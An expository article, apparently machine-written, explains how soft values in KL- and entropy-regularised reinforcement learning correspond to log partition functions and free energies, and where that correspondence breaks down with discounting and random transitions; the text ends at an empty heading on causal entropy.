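# Soft value functions as free energies: the partition function in entropy-regularised control

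## What are soft values, partition functions and free energies?

In entropy-regularised control, an agent earns reward and is penalised for departing from some default behaviour. The agent might be a robot, a game-playing program or a language model in training, and the default might be random action or the behaviour of an earlier version of the same system. Researchers compute the penalty with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. With this penalty, the best score the agent can achieve is the logarithm of an average of exponentiated rewards. Physicists have used the same expression for more than a century. They call the sum inside the logarithm a partition function, and the logarithm multiplied by minus the temperature a free energy. Control researchers call their version a soft value, because the logarithm of a sum of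 exponentials behaves like a smoothed maximum.

Most mistakes in moving between the two subjects are mistakes of sign or of an additive constant, so the definitions deserve some care.

### Markov decision processes

Reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning in which a system improves its behaviour from reward signals, usually starts from a Markov decision process. The process has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a probability p(s′ | s, a) of then moving to state s′. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of taking each action in each state. Following a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions, and the return R is the total reward along it.

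*Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (Blumenthal, Claussen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the set-up with a robot in an unfamiliar warehouse. The robot receives 1 for reaching a goal, 0 in an empty cell and −0.01 in a cell with an electrical hazard, and at any moment it has a 10% chance of breaking down. One route to the goal is long and free of hazards, while the other is direct but incurs a small penalty. The risk of breakdown makes the direct route better. In the general theory, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 has the same effect as this risk. It multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ, as though the process had a 1 − γ chance of stopping for good at each step. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth about 0.35 when it is ten steps away and 0.12 when it is twenty steps away.

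The value V(s) of a state is the expected return from that state onward, and Q(s, a) is the expected return once the first action is fixed. Under the best possible policy the values obey the Bellman equation,

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ],

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The rest of an optimal plan must itself be optimal, so anyone who knows the value of every next state need only choose one action well. Richard Bellman built the method of dynamic programming on this observation in the 1950s. In a finite, discounted problem of this kind there is always an optimal policy with no randomness in it.

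### Entropy and the charge for straying

The entropy of a distribution p is H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x), with natural logarithms. It is zero when one outcome is certain, and it reaches its maximum, log n, when n outcomes are equally likely. The KL divergence compares p with a second distribution q:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) log [ p(x) / q(x) ].

The KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal. Against a fair coin, a policy that picks heads 73% of the time has a divergence of 0.11, and one that always picks heads has log 2, or 0.69. Blumenthal and colleagues interpret the divergence using Sanov's theorem, under which the probability that N samples from q look like samples from p shrinks roughly as exp(−N × KL(p ‖ q)).

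Entropy regularisation subtracts a KL charge from the reward at every step. Write π0 for the reference policy, the default behaviour. The agent then maximises the expected value of

Σ γᵗ [ rₜ − (1/β) KLₜ ],

where KLₜ is the divergence of π from π0 in the state reached at step t. The parameter β, the inverse temperature, sets the weight of reward against the charge, so a large β makes straying cheap. The soft value V(s) is the largest expected total that any policy can achieve from s. The soft Q(s, a) is the same with the first action fixed. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, leave the first step's charge out of Q, since it does not depend on which action came first. They write τ for 1/β, and other papers write α or λ. The reference policy must also give every action some probability, an explicit assumption in *EVAL* (2025), a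 paper on maximising long-run average reward. An action that π0 rules out would carry an infinite charge.

Many algorithms have no reference policy and instead add a bonus for randomness, maximising the expected value of Σ γᵗ [ rₜ + (1/β) Hₜ ], where Hₜ is the entropy of the policy at step t. This is the Shannon convention, also known as maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. When π0 is uniform over n actions, KL(π ‖ π0) = log n − H(π), so the two objectives differ by (1/β) log n at each step. With two actions, β = 1 and γ = 0.99, the discounted sum of these differences is about 69, so two programs can choose identical actions while their value estimates differ by that amount. With continuous actions, the correspondence also needs a bounded range of actions, because no uniform distribution exists on an unbounded one. *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL* (2019) includes this condition.

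The KL and Shannon forms differ by an additive constant when every policy runs for the same number of steps. Papers usually call the difference a constant, but it isn't one when the length of an episode depends on what the agent does. *Will it Blend?* (2018), a paper on combining value functions, gives an example in which an agent stands one step from a goal. Moving Right reaches the goal, moving Left doesn't, and every step gives a reward of −1. With a uniform reference, β = 1 and the KL penalty, always choosing Right scores −1 − log 2 = −1.69, while the best policy chooses Left 18% of the time and scores −1.49. With the Shannon bonus, the best policy chooses Left 37% of the time, because each extra step adds another entropy bonus. Schulman and colleagues prefer the KL form because it is more general, and "soft value" without qualification means the KL version.

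### The Boltzmann distribution and Helmholtz free energy

A gas or a magnet has on the order of 10²³ parts, far too many for anyone to follow, so statistical mechanics assigns probabilities to microstates, the complete arrangements of all the parts. Let such a system exchange energy with a much larger body at a fixed temperature T, the heat bath. At equilibrium a microstate x with energy E(x) has probability

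p(x) = exp(−βE(x)) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(−βE(x)).

This is the Boltzmann distribution, and Z, the sum over all microstates, is the partition function. Here β = 1/(kT), where Boltzmann's constant k converts degrees into units of energy. Setting k = 1 makes 1/β the temperature.

Blumenthal and colleagues explain that the exponential comes from counting arrangements. All joint arrangements of system and bath are equally likely. When the system holds more energy, the bath holds less and therefore has fewer possible arrangements. The bath is so large that losing a little energy barely changes its temperature, so the number of its arrangements falls by the same factor for every unit of energy lost.

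At temperature 1, a system with two states, of energy 0 and 1, has weights 1 and e⁻¹ = 0.368, so Z = 1.368. The system is in the lower state with probability 0.731 and in the upper state with probability 0.269. Its mean energy U is therefore 0.269, and its entropy S, from the formula for H above, is 0.582.

Hermann von Helmholtz introduced free energy in 1882, to measure how much work a system can do at constant temperature. The Helmholtz free energy is mean energy minus temperature times entropy,

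F = U − TS.

(Chemists often write A for it, as does Liu (2024) in *Understanding Machine Learning Paradigms through the Lens of Statistical Thermodynamics*.) For the two-state system this gives 0.269 − 0.582 = −0.313. Computing it directly from the partition function gives the same number, −(1/β) log Z = −log 1.368 = −0.313.

The equilibrium distribution is also the one that minimises F. If the system were always in the lower state, its energy and entropy would both be zero, and so would F. If it split its time evenly between the two states, F would be 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193. The Boltzmann distribution gives F = −0.313, and every other distribution gives a higher value. The Boltzmann distribution is the unique minimiser for any set of energies and any positive temperature, and the proof takes a few lines of algebra.

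The sum in Z counts each microstate once, whereas the control version averages under the reference policy. Physicists can also use a weighted sum when several microstates share an energy, by listing that energy once and multiplying its term by the number of microstates. Giving the two states prior weights of one half each changes Z to 0.684 and F to 0.380. This raises the free energy by log 2, the same constant that separates the KL and Shannon conventions for two actions.

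### Matching the terms

The two-state system becomes a decision problem if an agent chooses once between an action with reward 0 and an action with reward −1, with a uniform reference policy and β = 1. Always taking the better action gives a reward of 0 and a penalty of 0.693 for departing from the reference, for a score of −0.693. Tossing a fair coin gives an expected reward of −0.5 and no penalty, for a score of −0.5. Choosing the better action with probability 0.731 gives an expected reward of −0.269 and a penalty of 0.111, for a score of −0.380, the highest of any policy. The soft value is therefore −0.380, the free energy with prior weights is +0.380, and the optimal policy is the Boltzmann distribution.

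| Control | Statistical mechanics | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Possible action or trajectory | Microstate | Same role |
| Return R | Energy E | E = −R |
| Reference policy π0 | Prior weights of the microstates | Same sign |
| Weight of reward, β | Inverse temperature, 1/(kT) | Equal when k = 1 |
| Average of exp(βR) under π0 | Partition function Z | Equal |
| Optimal policy | Boltzmann distribution | Equal |
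| Soft value V | Free energy F | V = −F |
| Optimal cost-to-go | Free energy F | Equal |

Most of the confusion about signs comes from the last two rows. Reinforcement learning maximises reward, while much of control engineering minimises cost and centres on the cost-to-go, the expected cost still to come from a given state. Arriojas, Adamczyk and colleagues (2021), in *Entropy Regularized Reinforcement Learning Using Large Deviation Theory*, convert one to the other by setting E = −R. Maximising the mean return minus (1/β) times the KL divergence is then the same as minimising the mean energy plus (1/β) times the KL divergence, and the minimum is F = −(1/β) log Z. The negative log partition function is therefore a cost-to-go and the positive log is the value, both up to the factor 1/β. *Relu and softplus neural nets as zero-sum turn-based games* (2025) likewise states that the value is the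 negative of the free energy, so maximising the value minimises the free energy.

"Value" can refer to different quantities. *A Theoretical Connection Between Statistical Physics and Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines it as minus the mean energy, which is the derivative of log Z with respect to β. In the example this is −0.269, the expected return without the KL penalty of 0.111. The Shannon convention gives +0.313, which is higher than any available reward. A KL soft value can never exceed the best available return, because the KL penalty is never negative.

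The match in the table is exact for a single choice, but over many steps in a stochastic environment it is exact only under further conditions.

### Why anyone adds the term

Blumenthal and colleagues call maximum entropy a postulate of this branch of reinforcement learning. No physical law requires the entropy term, and its users adopt it for practical reasons, such as exploration. An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated value may never cross a hazard cell to find the short route behind it. A common remedy is to act at random a small fraction of the time. An entropy term instead keeps every action possible and makes those with higher estimated values more likely.

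Another reason is stability during learning. *Cautious Policy Programming* (2021) uses both terms. The entropy bonus makes the policy robust to errors in the estimated values, and the KL penalty, measured from the previous iteration's policy, limits the size of each update. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different kind of instability, in which separate training runs of the same algorithm often end in different behaviour. It proves that if the temperature grows in proportion to the disagreement between two runs' Q-values, the KL divergence between their policies stays below a fixed bound. On 18 simulated control tasks, an algorithm based on this result cut the divergence between runs by up to a factor of a hundred and the variance in return by about half, though it needed somewhat more data to learn. The paper also found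 that simply increasing the entropy can impair learning and amplify errors in the value estimates.

A third use keeps a system near behaviour that is already good. In *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) the reference policy comes from expert demonstrations, and developers who fine-tune language models often use the pretrained model as π0. According to *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022), the KL penalty discourages exploration where the reference policy is nearly deterministic and encourages it where the reference policy gives several actions similar probability.

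Several fields arrived at the same formula separately. Blumenthal and colleagues trace it through control theory, probabilistic inference, thermodynamics, machine learning and optimal transport, which studies how to move one distribution into another at the lowest cost. They note that researchers sometimes rediscovered the ideas in another field's language. In stochastic control the formula appears as the Cole–Hopf transformation, a logarithmic change of variable that makes a nonlinear equation linear. Physicists who study rare events in random processes reached it through large-deviation theory, which describes how fast small probabilities shrink. The free-energy principle in neuroscience uses the term "free energy" for a related quantity. Economists know the Boltzmann distribution as the multinomial logit model of choice between discrete options, in which the logarithm of the sum measures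 how much the whole set of options is worth to the person choosing.

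## Why is a soft value the logarithm of a partition function?

In the example of a single choice between rewards of 0 and −1, the best possible score, −0.380, equals the logarithm of the partition function, log Z. The same equality holds for any set of rewards because the objective can always be rearranged into log Z minus a penalty.

### One decision

Suppose the agent picks one action a and receives r(a), and the reference policy π0 gives every action some probability. The agent maximises

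J(π) = Σ π(a) r(a) − (1/β) KL(π ‖ π0).

Define the partition function and the Boltzmann policy, written π*, as

Z = Σ π0(a) exp(βr(a)) and π*(a) = π0(a) exp(βr(a)) / Z.

Taking the logarithm of the second definition and solving for the reward gives

r(a) = (1/β) log Z + (1/β) log [ π*(a) / π0(a) ].

Each reward is therefore a constant, the same for all actions, plus a log ratio. Now put this expression into J(π). The constant comes through the average unchanged, because probabilities sum to one. In the remaining terms π0 appears once in the reward and once in the KL charge, and the two cancel. What is left is

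J(π) = (1/β) log Z − (1/β) KL(π ‖ π*).

Only the last term depends on the policy. It is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so the maximum is (1/β) log Z, and only the Boltzmann policy π* reaches it. Any other policy falls short by (1/β) KL(π ‖ π*).

In the two-action example, the divergence from the Boltzmann policy is 0.120 for a fair coin and 0.313 for always taking the better action. Subtracting these from −0.380 gives the scores already found for the two policies. The formula also shows that small departures from the Boltzmann policy lower the score very little. An agent that takes the better action 70% of the time instead of 73.1% loses 0.031 in expected reward, but its KL penalty falls by almost as much, so its score drops by only 0.0024.

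Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, proves the result in nearly the same way, by multiplying and dividing by the normalising sum inside the logarithm. Arslan, Theodorou and Tsiotras (2014), in *Information-Theoretic Stochastic Optimal Control via Incremental Sampling-based Algorithms*, start from Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. It follows that the free energy is a lower bound on the expected cost plus the KL penalty. The rearrangement also shows that some policy reaches the bound and how far above it any given policy is, which Jensen's inequality alone does not.

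Probabilists know the result as the Donsker–Varadhan formula, after a 1975 paper by Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan. It is also called the Gibbs variational principle. *Measure concentration and the weak Pinsker property* (2017) describes it as essentially Gibbs' own principle from his work on the foundations of statistical physics, with rigorous treatments going back to Solomon Kullback in information theory and to Sanov's work on large deviations.

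*InFlow* (2026), a paper on planning seasonal energy storage, uses the formula from right to left to solve a KL-regularised choice of controls in closed form. Using it from left to right turns the logarithm of an average exponential into a worst-case problem, in which an imagined adversary may change the transition probabilities, subject to a KL penalty. The same log-sum-exp can therefore describe a cautious planner, if the adversary chooses the probabilities, or an agent penalised for departing from its default policy, if the agent chooses them.

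### What the principle assumes

With finitely many actions and finite rewards, the proof requires only that the policy give zero probability to any action that has zero probability under the reference. With infinitely many actions, Z may be infinite. Suppose the reference draws a number a from a standard normal distribution and the reward is a². Then Z = 1/√(1 − 2β) for β < 1/2, and Z is infinite for β ≥ 1/2. In the infinite case, the agent can gain without limit by moving its choices further from zero, because the reward grows faster than the penalty for departing from the reference.

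A finite Z doesn't guarantee that an optimal policy exists. *The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes* (2026) requires only a finite Z for the formula, but for some distribution to attain the maximum, it also requires the average of |f| exp(f) under the reference to be finite, where f = βr. This second condition fails, for example, when β = 1, the actions are numbered 2, 3, 4 and so on, and action n has reward log n and reference probability proportional to 1/(n² log² n). Here Z is finite, but the Boltzmann policy has an infinite expected reward and an infinite KL penalty, so its score is undefined. Other policies' scores come arbitrarily close to log Z, but none reaches it.

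The reference weights don't have to sum to one. *Information on trajectories* (Balsubramani, 2026) states the equality, including the exact shortfall, for any finite measure. If each of n actions has weight 1, the KL term becomes minus the entropy and Z becomes Σ exp(βr(a)), which is the Shannon convention. *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* (Akbaş, Saldı and colleagues, 2026) bounds the soft value in this convention below by the largest reward and above by that reward plus (1/β) log n.

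The expected reward must also be linear in the policy, which holds whenever each action has a fixed reward. This assumption fails for an agent rewarded for visiting many different states, because the reward for a visit depends on how often the agent already goes there. Milosevic, Kataoka and colleagues (2026), in *The Dually Flat Geometry of Planning as Inference*, handle such objectives by solving a sequence of problems, each with a linear reward.

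### Many decisions, with no chance in the environment

Suppose that taking action a in state s always leads to the same next state, f(s, a), and that the process ends in a terminal state that may have its own reward. Rahme and Adams begin with this case in *A Theoretical Connection Between Statistical Physics and Reinforcement Learning* and consider it realistic for many robotics and drone control tasks.

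Start one step before the end. Each action yields its own reward plus a known terminal reward, so the agent faces a single decision and the proof above applies. That gives the soft value of every state one step from the end. Two steps from the end, each action yields its reward plus one of these soft values, which is again a known number. Working backwards in this way produces the soft Bellman equation for deterministic transitions,

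V(s) = (1/β) log Σ π0(a | s) exp( β [ r(s, a) + V(f(s, a)) ] ).

It is the ordinary Bellman equation with a log-average-exponential in place of the maximum. Writing Z(s) = exp(βV(s)) removes the logarithm:

Z(s) = Σ π0(a | s) exp(βr(s, a)) Z(f(s, a)).

The unknown Zs now appear only multiplied by fixed numbers and added together, so the recursion is linear. Substituting the equation into itself until every branch reaches a terminal state leaves one term for each trajectory τ:

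Z(s) = Σ π0(τ) exp(βR(τ)),

where π0(τ) is the product of the reference probabilities along the trajectory and R(τ) is its return. The soft value of the starting state is (1/β) times the logarithm of this sum.

The optimal policy chooses action a with probability π0(a | s) exp(βr(s, a)) Z(f(s, a)) / Z(s). When these probabilities are multiplied along a trajectory, each Z in a numerator cancels against the denominator of the next step. The product is π0(τ) exp(βR(τ)) / Z(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. An agent that chooses each action using only π0, the immediate rewards and the values of the next states therefore produces the Boltzmann distribution over whole trajectories.

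A shorter derivation treats each trajectory as a single action and applies the Gibbs principle once. Arslan and colleagues do this for systems in continuous time and note, with surprise, that the bound doesn't need the principle of optimality. Arriojas and colleagues write the same bound for undiscounted problems with a fixed number of steps. The derivation is valid only if the agent can produce whatever distribution over trajectories the formula requires. In a deterministic environment it can, because its actions determine the trajectory. Arriojas and colleagues study an agent that may also alter the environment's transition probabilities, and they find that the optimal solution leaves deterministic transitions unchanged. When transitions are random, the Boltzmann distribution over trajectories may require favourable transitions to occur more often than the agent can make them occur.

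The exact shortfall also carries over. The KL divergence between two distributions over trajectories splits into one divergence per step, averaged over the states that the policy being scored visits. Balsubramani uses this chain rule to divide the slack in a bound among the steps of a random process. In control, a policy's total loss is therefore the sum of its local losses, and a bad choice in a state the policy never reaches adds nothing to the total.

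Text generation fits the deterministic case exactly. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) treats the text written so far as the state and the next token, a word or a fragment of one, as the action. The transition appends the token. The soft value of a partial text is the log partition function over all its continuations. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ continuations of 100 tokens. The recursion doesn't reduce the computation, because different texts never lead to the same state.

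If trajectories can loop, the partition function may not converge. In *Will it Blend?*, the agent is one step from a goal and receives a reward of −1 for every move. If Left keeps it where it is, then with a uniform reference and β = 1 the recursion is Z = ½e⁻¹(1 + Z), so Z = 0.225 and the soft value is −1.49, as given earlier. The Shannon convention drops the factor of ½, so Z = e⁻¹(1 + Z), which gives Z = 0.582. If moves had zero reward, the Shannon equation would become Z = 1 + Z, which has no solution, because infinitely many trajectories reach the goal and each would add 1 to Z.

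Rahme and Adams count every trajectory with weight 1, as in the Shannon convention, so their sum can diverge. To prevent this, they multiply each trajectory's weight by exp(μ) for every step, where μ is zero or negative and penalises length. The corresponding quantity in physics is the chemical potential, which governs how readily a system takes on more particles. When no step has a positive reward and no state offers more than d actions, any μ below −log d makes the sum finite. A uniform reference over d actions already contributes a factor of 1/d per step, the same as setting μ = −log d. A reference made of true probabilities needs no further penalty if returns have an upper limit, because the probabilities of all finished trajectories sum to at most one.

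### The same sum in a chain of magnets

Physicists have an old method for sums of this form. Suppose N magnets stand in a row, each pointing up or down, and only neighbours interact. A neighbouring pair has energy −1 if the two magnets agree and +1 if they differ. There are 2ᴺ arrangements, but the sum can be computed without listing them because the weight of each arrangement is a product of factors, one for each neighbouring pair. The four possible factors fit in a 2 × 2 table called the transfer matrix. Multiplying by this matrix adds one magnet to the row and sums over both its directions, so the work grows in proportion to N instead of doubling with each magnet.

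The linear recursion for Z(s) is the same calculation as the transfer-matrix calculation for a row of magnets. The position in the row corresponds to the time step, the direction of a magnet to the state, and the energy of a neighbouring pair to minus the reward for moving from one state to the next. In the control version, an agent at each step either stays, for a reward of 1, or switches, for a reward of −1. Over ten steps there are 1,024 trajectories. With β = 1, each multiplication by the transfer matrix contributes a factor of e + e⁻¹ = 3.086, so the Shannon soft value is 10 log 3.086 = 11.27. With a uniform reference, the soft value is 4.34. The optimal agent stays 88% of the time.

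Rahme and Adams write their recursion in this form, with one row and one column for each state. Arriojas and colleagues use a matrix whose rows and columns correspond to state-action pairs. Each entry is a reference transition probability multiplied by exp(βr), and each entry of the matrix's Nth power is the total weight of all N-step paths between the corresponding pairs.

The comparison is exact, but there are two practical differences. Physicists can start from either end of the row, while a controller must work backwards from the end because choosing an action requires the value of what lies ahead. The saving in computation also depends on trajectories merging. With two states, ten steps take only ten small multiplications because many trajectories pass through the same state, whereas in text generation trajectories do not merge.

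### A tree with four endings

Rahme and Adams illustrate their construction with a small decision tree in which the agent first chooses among three actions. Action 1 leads to a choice between two endings, each with a return of 1. Action 2 leads to a single ending with a return of 1, and action 3 to a single ending with a return of 0. There are no other rewards. Their formulas are for general β and μ, but the numbers here use β = 2 and μ = 0.

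Three trajectories have weight e² and one has weight 1, so Z = 3e² + 1 ≈ 23.17 and the soft value in the Shannon convention is ½ log Z ≈ 1.571. This is the sum of the mean return under the Boltzmann distribution, 0.957, and the temperature, ½, times the entropy of that distribution, 1.229, which gives 0.615.

| First action | Endings | Weight | Probability when each ending counts | Probability when the number of endings is ignored |
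|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two, each with return 1 | 2e² = 14.78 | 0.638 | 0.468 |
| 2 | One, with return 1 | e² = 7.39 | 0.319 | 0.468 |
| 3 | One, with return 0 | 1 | 0.043 | 0.063 |

Actions 1 and 2 both guarantee a return of 1, but the optimal policy takes action 1 twice as often because twice as many good trajectories pass through it and all good trajectories are equally likely. The state after action 1 has a soft value of 1 + ½ log 2 = 1.347, because the agent earns an entropy bonus for its second choice. The state after action 2 has a soft value of 1, because the agent has no choice left to make. The ratio of the two probabilities is exp(2 × 0.347) = 2, and it is the same at any other β.

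A policy that weights each action by the exponential of its expected return gives the first two actions equal probability, as in the last column. If it also gives the two endings after action 1 equal probability, its distribution over trajectories has a divergence of 0.0595 from the Boltzmann distribution. By the shortfall formula, the policy falls short of the soft value by half that divergence, about 0.030.

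Rahme and Adams write that their policy resembles a Boltzmann policy but strictly isn't one. This is because they define value as the mean return (0.957 at the start of the tree) rather than the free-energy quantity (1.571). The Boltzmann formula gives the last column if the exponent uses mean returns, and exactly their policy if it uses soft values.

Their preference for the branch with more endings also depends on how the reference policy weights the trajectories. If the reference is uniform over the available actions in each state, it reaches each ending after action 1 with probability 1/6 and the single ending after action 2 with probability 1/3. Action 1 is then no longer twice as likely as action 2. Each has probability 0.468, and the soft value is ½ log [ (2e² + 1)/3 ] = 0.830. To recover their policy under a KL penalty, the reference must make all four trajectories equally likely,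 which means taking the first actions with probabilities ½, ¼ and ¼. The KL and Shannon forms differ here by more than a constant because the states offer different numbers of actions.

Under a KL penalty, an agent does better when a larger share of the reference's options turn out well. Todorov shows this with shortest paths on a graph, where the reference is a random walk. At one state, every available path is equally short, so the agent can follow the random walk and incur no KL penalty. At another, only some of the moves are good, and steering towards them adds a penalty of 0.6 to the path length.

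### Discounting

A discount factor γ multiplies the next state's value inside the exponent, so that

V(s) = (1/β) log Σ π0(a | s) exp( β [ r(s, a) + γV(f(s, a)) ] ).

Each state is still a one-step problem with a Boltzmann policy and a log partition function. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, derive the Shannon form of this equation directly from the Gibbs principle. The value is still minus a free energy, but only for the single step, where the energy of an action is −Q(s, a), as in *Relu and softplus neural nets as zero-sum turn-based games*. Unlike the energies of a simple magnet, these energies change with temperature, because Q contains later soft values.

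The sum over trajectories doesn't survive. In terms of Z the equation becomes

Z(s) = Σ π0(a | s) exp(βr(s, a)) Z(f(s, a))^γ.

The next partition function is raised to the power of the discount factor γ. Because a power of a sum is not the sum of the powers, repeated substitution no longer produces one term per trajectory. Todorov tabulates the equations for finite-horizon, total, average and discounted cost, and only the discounted one is nonlinear.

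In the decision tree with γ = 0.9, the two good endings after action 1 count as 2^0.9 = 1.87 endings instead of 2, and the probability of action 1 falls from 0.638 to 0.609. The soft value is 1.370. Summing over the four trajectories with their discounted returns, 0.81 for each good ending, would give 1.391 instead.

The gap arises because the objective discounts the KL penalty along with the reward, while a KL divergence between whole trajectories counts every step's penalty in full. The plain sum therefore solves a different problem, in which only the rewards are discounted. An agent solving that problem behaves at step t as though its inverse temperature were βγᵗ, so it drifts back towards its reference policy. With γ = 0.9, the inverse temperature falls to 12% of its initial value after twenty steps. Discounting also makes the policy sensitive to the order in which rewards arrive. Rahme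 and Adams note that their length penalty does not, although both methods make infinite sums converge.

The discounted equation can still be solved by iteration without the trajectory sum. Akbaş and colleagues prove that a log-sum-exp never changes by more than the largest change in its inputs. Each pass of the soft Bellman equation therefore multiplies the largest error in the values by at most γ, and repeated passes converge to a single solution. At γ = 0.9, fifty passes reduce that error to at most about half a percent of its original size.

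Treating the discount as a 1 − γ chance of stopping at each step does not by itself restore the sum. Milosevic and colleagues build the discount into the process as a chance of restarting and obtain a single log Z, but they define it as a maximum over the long-run frequencies with which the agent visits each state and action, not as a sum over discounted trajectories. Simply including the random stops in the trajectory average replaces Z^γ with γZ + (1 − γ), which is linear in Z but too large whenever Z differs from 1. For example, if the next state has a soft value of 1, with β = 2 and γ = 0.9, the discounted value should be 0.9, but the linear formula gives 0.955. The extra 0.055 comes from treating the stop, a chance event in the environment, as something the agent could make less likely by accepting a penalty.

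## Does the identity hold when the environment is random?

With random transitions, the soft value is not the logarithm of a partition function over whole trajectories. The trajectory average is wrong for a slipping wheel or an opponent's unexpected move in the same way that it was wrong for the random stop.

### Two recursions

An agent that controls only its actions has to take whatever next state the environment produces. The value of an action is therefore its reward plus the plain average of the soft values that might follow:

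Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

The trajectory partition function Z(s) averages exp(βR) over every trajectory from s. It uses the reference policy for the actions and the environment's own probabilities for the transitions. Separating the first step from the rest gives a linear recursion,

Z(s) = Σ π0(a | s) exp(βr(s, a)) Σ p(s′ | s, a) Z(s′),

where the outer sum runs over actions and the inner sum over next states. Writing V for (1/β) log Z turns this into

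Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + (1/β) log Σ p(s′ | s, a) exp(βV(s′)).

The soft Bellman equation and the trajectory recursion both compute V(s) from Q as (1/β) log Σ π0(a | s) exp(βQ(s, a)). They differ only in how they handle random transitions. The soft Bellman equation averages the values of the possible next states, while the trajectory recursion exponentiates them, averages the results, and takes the logarithm. By Jensen's inequality, the trajectory recursion gives a value at least as large. The two agree when all possible next states have the same value, as they always do in a deterministic environment.

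Some papers use "soft value" for the trajectory version. Arriojas and colleagues do this, and Levine (2018) does at first in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*. Calling (1/β) log Z the trajectory value avoids this ambiguity.

### A lottery

Suppose β = 5, the reference policy is uniform, and the agent chooses between a sure reward of 0.6 and a fair coin flip that pays 1 or 0.

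| | Soft Bellman equation | Trajectory partition function |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the sure reward | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Score of the coin | 0.5 | 0.863 |
| Probability of choosing the coin | 0.38 | 0.79 |
| Value of the whole choice | 0.556 | 0.772 |

The trajectory score of the coin is (1/5) log [(e⁵ + 1)/2] = 0.863, well above its average reward of 0.5. An agent that follows the resulting policy scores only 0.486, not the predicted 0.772, because its average reward is 0.521 and its KL penalty is 0.035. It would do better to ignore the rewards and follow the reference policy, which scores 0.55.

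Levine explains that one very valuable outcome can dominate the exponential average, even when other likely outcomes are terrible. If losing the coin toss cost 1,000 instead of paying nothing, the coin's average payout would fall to −499.5, but its trajectory score would fall only from 0.863 to 0.861.

### Choosing one's luck at a price

By the Gibbs principle, the logarithm in the trajectory recursion is the best score of an agent that in effect chooses the next state and pays a KL penalty for departing from the environment's true transition probabilities p. Arriojas, Adamczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Inference Approach for Entropy Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics*, write this out as

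Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ p*(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − (1/β) KL(p* ‖ p),

where p* gives each next state a probability proportional to p exp(βV(s′)). In the lottery, p* makes the coin win 99.3% of the time. The average payout becomes 0.993, the penalty for altering the coin is 0.131, and the difference is the score of 0.863.

The penalty for making an outcome of probability p certain is (1/β) log(1/p), which grows slowly as p shrinks. At β = 5, it is only 2.76 for a one-in-a-million outcome. A ticket that pays 10 with that probability therefore has a trajectory score of 7.24, although its average payout is 0.00001. Rahme and Adams, in *A Theoretical Connection Between Statistical Physics and Reinforcement Learning*, likewise conclude that the recursion encourages bets on very unlikely gains. In some problems, the agent can change the transition probabilities subject to this penalty, and the trajectory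 value is then correct.

Decision theorists call this formula the certainty equivalent under exponential utility, the sure amount that a person with such a utility would accept in place of a gamble. Ronald Howard and James Matheson built this criterion into Markov decision processes in 1972, and control engineers call the approach risk-sensitive control. For small β, the certainty equivalent is roughly the mean plus β/2 times the variance, so variance raises the value when β is positive. The coin is worth more than the sure reward once β passes about 0.82. A negative β makes the agent cautious, and at β = −5 the coin is worth only 0.137.

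Risk-sensitive control treats the attitude to risk as a separate choice. In the trajectory partition function, by contrast, β sets the penalty on both the agent's departures from its default policy and its imagined influence over the environment. Raising β to let the agent depart more freely from its default policy therefore also makes the agent more risk-seeking.

### A distribution that no policy can produce

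In a deterministic environment, the optimal policy produces the Boltzmann distribution over trajectories. In the lottery, no policy can.

| Outcome | Return | Probability under the reference | Boltzmann distribution | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure reward | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.212 | 0.623 |
| Coin wins | 1 | 0.25 | 0.783 | 0.189 |
| Coin loses | 0 | 0.25 | 0.005 | 0.189 |

The agent cannot influence the coin, so winning and losing are equally likely under every policy. But the Boltzmann distribution makes winning about 148 times as likely as losing.

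Blumenthal and colleagues, in their September 2026 review, accordingly describe the Boltzmann distribution P* as a possibly unrealisable target. The optimal policy is the one whose own trajectory distribution, Pπ, has the smallest divergence KL(Pπ ‖ P*). The environment's transition probabilities appear in both distributions, so they cancel in the log ratio, leaving only the return and the policy's KL penalty. Minimising the divergence is therefore the same as maximising the soft objective, and

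V = (1/β) log Z − (1/β) min KL(Pπ ‖ P*),

where the minimum runs over all policies. In the lottery the smallest divergence is 1.08, and a fifth of that is the gap between 0.772 and 0.556. The trajectory value remains an upper limit on the soft value, but the agent can reach it only if some policy reproduces P* exactly.

The order of the two distributions in the divergence matters. Blumenthal and colleagues chose KL(Pπ ‖ P*) because estimating it requires samples from the policy, which an agent can collect by acting, and not from P*, which nobody knows how to sample in advance. In the reverse order, KL(P* ‖ Pπ), the closest policy takes each action as often as P* does, so it picks the coin 79% of the time. That figure is correct for a different problem, in which many agents choose at random and an observer keeps each run with probability proportional to exp(5R). The coin will be the choice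 in 79% of the kept runs, and almost all of those will be runs where the coin happened to win. Control as inference frames the problem this way, which is why the error comes up so often there.

### Causal entropy

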